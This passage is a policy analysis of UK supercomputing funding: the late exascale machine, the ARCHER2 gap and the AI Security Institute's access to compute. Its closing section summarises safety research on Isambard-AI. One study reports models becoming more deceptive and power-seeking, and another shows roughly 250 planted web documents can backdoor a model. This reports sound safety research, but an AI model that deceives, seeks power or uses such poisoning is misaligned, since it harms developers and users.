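The panel had wanted an exascale machine by 2026. If the current schedule holds, the new computer will reach researchers more than a year late, and it may be slower than an exaflop. The shelving explains only part of the delay. To meet the 2026 date, UKRI needed a signed contract by the middle of 2025, which already looked difficult in July 2024, when it had no approved business case. The project was then shelved for ten months. After the money came back, UKRI and DSIT took even longer, more than 13 months, to launch the procurement.

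One benefit of the wait was that scientists had more time to adapt their software to accelerators. Parsons reports that they have converted many widely used programs, and that several important ones will be ready when the machine opens. Work on more specialised programs continues.

### The gap after ARCHER2

UKRI scheduled access to ARCHER2 to end on 20 November 2026. The auditors expected engineers to switch on its replacement in December 2027 and researchers to start using it early in 2028. Users could therefore be without either machine for up to 16 months.

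Parsons wrote that UKRI had "inexplicably" decided to close ARCHER2 before the new machine arrived. EPCC runs ARCHER2 and has an interest in keeping it open, but the machine was still supporting a lot of research. Researchers have used it to study the safety of nuclear reactors, the spread of airborne diseases indoors and the layout of wind farms. According to the University of Edinburgh, an evaluation that UKRI commissioned from London Economics linked it to more than 2,100 publications in 20 fields.

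The National Audit Office says supercomputers often need replacing after about five years, because suppliers become unwilling to support old models and newer machines overtake them. ARCHER2 opened in November 2021 as the 22nd fastest in the world and had fallen to 88th by the time of the audit. These are good reasons to close it eventually, but they do not explain why UKRI could not keep it running for one more year, especially as the government had already extended its life to November 2026. UKRI may have decided that the money would do more good on newer machines. The auditors criticised the planning behind the gap and concluded that DSIT and UKRI had not acted quickly enough to replace ARCHER2.

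UKRI told the auditors that it could limit the damage by funding a few additional systems, due to open in 2026–27, and giving priority to researchers who would otherwise have used ARCHER2. It began looking for hosts for the first of these National Compute Resources in October 2025, according to the ARCHER2 newsletter (ARCHER2, 2025). That left little more than a year to choose the sites and get the machines running before ARCHER2 closed.

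UKRI had told certain projects that they would move to the new systems, according to ARCHER2's user guide. Others had to apply for time without knowing which computer they would get. In *Applying to use high performance computing services*, the Natural Environment Research Council advised scientists who would need a similar machine after ARCHER2's closure to keep selecting it on the form until UKRI confirmed the alternatives. Projects that move to an interim system and then to Edinburgh in 2028 will have to transfer their data and adapt their software twice in about 16 months.

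## The pledge and the Frontier AI Taskforce

In March 2023, the month of Hunt's Budget, the government also announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. It did so in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its security and foreign policy. The taskforce later became the government's AI safety body, and in November 2023 ministers promised it priority use of the new AI computers. Its budget was separate from the £900 million, although this connection makes the pledge easy to mistake for AI safety money.

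### Two sums of £100 million

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, announced £100 million to start the taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes this money as "on top of" the £900 million for the exascale machine and the AIRR. Much of the confusion about whether the £900 million included the taskforce's money comes from the AIRR's first budget, which was also about £100 million but was part of the £900 million.

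| | Taskforce | AIRR |
|---|---|---|
| First budget | £100m | about £100m |
| Announced | April 2023 | March 2023 |
| Relation to the £900m | Additional | Included |
| Purpose | Staff, research and AI projects | Computers for AI researchers |
| What followed | AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | Raised to £300m; Isambard-AI and Dawn |

Ministers also expected the taskforce to "play a crucial role" in directing DSIT's computing money from the Budget towards the UK's capability in foundation models. The taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, but neither of its 2023 progress reports mentions the exascale machine.

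### From "sovereign" capability to safety

The taskforce's first aims were largely industrial. Ministers modelled it on the Covid vaccines taskforce and wanted it to build "sovereign" national capabilities, so that British public services could benefit from foundation models. It was to fund infrastructure for these models and buy AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety was part of the plan from the start, but mainly as a condition for wider use. Donelan argued that businesses and the public needed to trust AI before they would adopt it with confidence.

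The taskforce's emphasis shifted towards safety over the summer. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak spoke of building British "leadership in AI safety and development". The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) made little mention of development in its first progress report under its new name, published on 7 September. Hogarth described the mission as building a research team to evaluate risks from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. He warned that models with better programming or biology skills could increase the threat of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wrote that AI companies would be "marking their own homework" without neutral testers.

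In November 2023, the government made the split formal by turning the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body that would continue its safety research and testing (UK government, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). The taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities, stayed with policy officials in DSIT. The Sovereign AI Unit later took up a similar industrial aim.

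Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's researchers became the core of the new institute. The department had one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reports that there were 23 technical researchers by February 2024. The organisation took its present name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), on 14 February 2025. It now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

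### Why government researchers wanted a supercomputer

Testing a commercial AI model often requires little hardware, because the model runs on the company's computers while the tester sends it questions and scores the answers. Several large AI companies agreed in June 2023 to give the taskforce early access to their models, so it could do much of this testing without a supercomputer.

Other safety research needs more control over the model. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers, so they usually need to run it on a machine where they can record and alter those calculations. Researchers studying how training data affects behaviour may have to train several versions of a model from scratch on different data, and each version can occupy many GPUs for days or weeks.

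Hogarth wanted government researchers to have the same resources as their counterparts at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. In its second progress report, on 30 October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce complained of a "compute divide" between industry and researchers in universities and government, and gave large-scale interpretability experiments as an example of what public machines would allow. Cambridge researchers had earlier asked the Future of Compute panel for more computing power for safety research in universities.

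Public computers also suited the taskforce because it was set up to be independent of AI companies. If it had relied on those companies for hardware as well as access to models, the companies could have limited which experiments it ran. A large machine may also have helped it recruit staff, since Hogarth admitted that the government could not match the companies' pay.

### The promise of priority access

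On 1 November 2023, the day they tripled the AIRR's budget, ministers promised the taskforce "priority access to the connected computing tools", meaning Isambard-AI and Dawn (UK government, *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*). The paper that set up the institute repeated the promise of priority access to the AIRR, but neither document extended it to the exascale machine. In November 2026, however, the AI Security Institute's website still advertised priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute in the AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme".

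In 2023 the government did not say how many GPU-hours the institute's "priority" access would include, or whether the institute could go ahead of other users in the queue. Slides from the 2024 *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* run by STFC, a research council within UKRI, show that UKRI would manage access to Isambard-AI and decide which uses came first. The institute's priority therefore depended on UKRI's decisions.

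DSIT made a firmer commitment in July 2025, when it guaranteed AISI a dedicated share of the AIRR for work such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It did so in its plans for allocating the AIRR, where it did not mention the Edinburgh supercomputer.

### What AISI received

The taskforce's first computing power came from outside the AIRR. In September 2023 it was working with No10 Data Science, a team in Downing Street, to get its researchers enough compute to begin interpretability work and fine-tuning (training an existing model further). Ministers had said the AIRR machines would be running from summer 2024, but until early 2025 only Isambard-AI's first cabinet was working, with about 3% of the final number of GPUs.

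AISI has used the machine since those early pilots. The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) reports that AISI relies on it for work ranging from day-to-day coding to large-scale training of AI models. This confirms regular use, but the university was promoting its own computer and does not say how many GPU-hours AISI has used.

Isambard-AI cannot host all of AISI's work. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) reports that the team securing the Bristol machines had to meet extra access-control and cybersecurity requirements to support the institute. Even so, the machines are suitable only for material classed as Official, the lowest of the government's three security levels. AISI's work includes testing whether models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it would have to run any test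 involving Secret or Top Secret material elsewhere.

AISI probably also rents commercial computing. *Software Engineer*, an advert for a job there, lists experience with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as a desirable skill. This is weak evidence, because an employer may ask for such experience without using either service heavily.

The August 2024 cuts did not affect Isambard-AI or Dawn, so AISI lost no machine it was using, only the prospect of using the exascale computer and a larger AIRR.

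The £1.5 billion figure on AISI's website seems to date from before those cuts. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* mentioned a £1.5 billion government investment in AI computing. Three months later the new government shelved most of it, but its 2025 commitments have since brought the total above £2 billion. The website's figure therefore doesn't overstate the total announced, but most of that money has yet to pay for a computer that AISI can use.

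### Safety research on Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten projects from the machine's first year, two of them on AI safety. Both safety projects concern pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a large collection of text. Researchers could not have done either study by sending questions to a finished commercial model.

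Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group in Cambridge, studied whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes the model behave badly. Training data contains many novels and articles about dangerous machines, and a model that learns it is an AI might imitate those machines. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the researchers trained language models from scratch and added artificial news stories, research articles and fiction to the training text, some portraying AI favourably and some unfavourably.

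The models trained on more text about bad AI became more prone to deception and power-seeking. Adding positive material cut the rate of misaligned behaviour in the researchers' tests from 45% to 9%, and the university reports a strong effect even when this material made up 0.1% of the data. The improvement lasted through post-training, in which developers train a model further to behave as they want, and the models' abilities changed little. Adding the material late in pretraining also worked.

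Geodesic did not establish whether the method would prevent more sophisticated misbehaviour, or whether its effect would persist after more post-training. The second question matters in practice because commercial developers usually do far more post-training than a small research group can afford. Still, large AI companies have taken an interest in the approach, and OpenAI has used Geodesic's artificial texts in its experiments.

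AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied how attackers could sabotage AI models through their training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker could plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The researchers tested how many malicious documents this would take in models of different sizes.

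About 250 malicious documents, which one person could write, were enough to attack models across a wide range of sizes. Most people in the field had assumed that a larger model would need proportionally more, which would make the largest models hard to attack. If the number stays the same as developers use more training text, the malicious documents will be an ever smaller fraction of the total and may be harder to find. An attack on a commercial model would still depend on how well its developer filtered the data.

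Researchers outside government have used the machine for safety research through both Bristol's supercomputing centre and AISI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Geodesic thanked the centre for access. In a later study of model training, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), it wrote that AISI's grant of computing time had made the work possible.

### Safety funding or science funding?

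The government did not count the £900 million as AI safety spending. When it set up the institute, it cited only the taskforce's £100 million to support its claim that the UK was providing "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". The day after the Budget, it had justified the £900 million by pointing to climate research, new drugs and the potential of AI, without mentioning safety research.

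The split of the money is another reason not to call the pledge safety funding. The promise of November 2023 covered only the AIRR, which accounted for about £100 million of the original £900 million. Even if safety researchers had used all the computing time this bought, they would have received about a ninth of the pledge.

It is more plausible that concern about safety helped the AIRR win its next £200 million. Ministers announced the increase on the first day of the AI Safety Summit and presented the computers as tools for making advanced AI safe. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues also link the summit to the decision to prioritise safety and trustworthiness research on the AIRR. But even this money was not only for safety, since the same announcement promised breakthroughs in drug discovery and clean energy.

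More recent calls for projects have favoured fields other than AI safety. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, the large call that closed in July 2026, does not include it among its priorities. Companies also want much more computing time. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours in total, about 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

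No figure has been published for the share of computing time that goes to safety research. The university gives the GPU-hours for several of its ten featured projects, including one million for a company working on dementia, but not for either of the two safety studies. The university chose the ten from about 1,000 projects, so having two safety studies among them doesn't imply a 20% share. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that the £900 million was general funding for science and industry, and that safety researchers have made real use of the smaller part of it.
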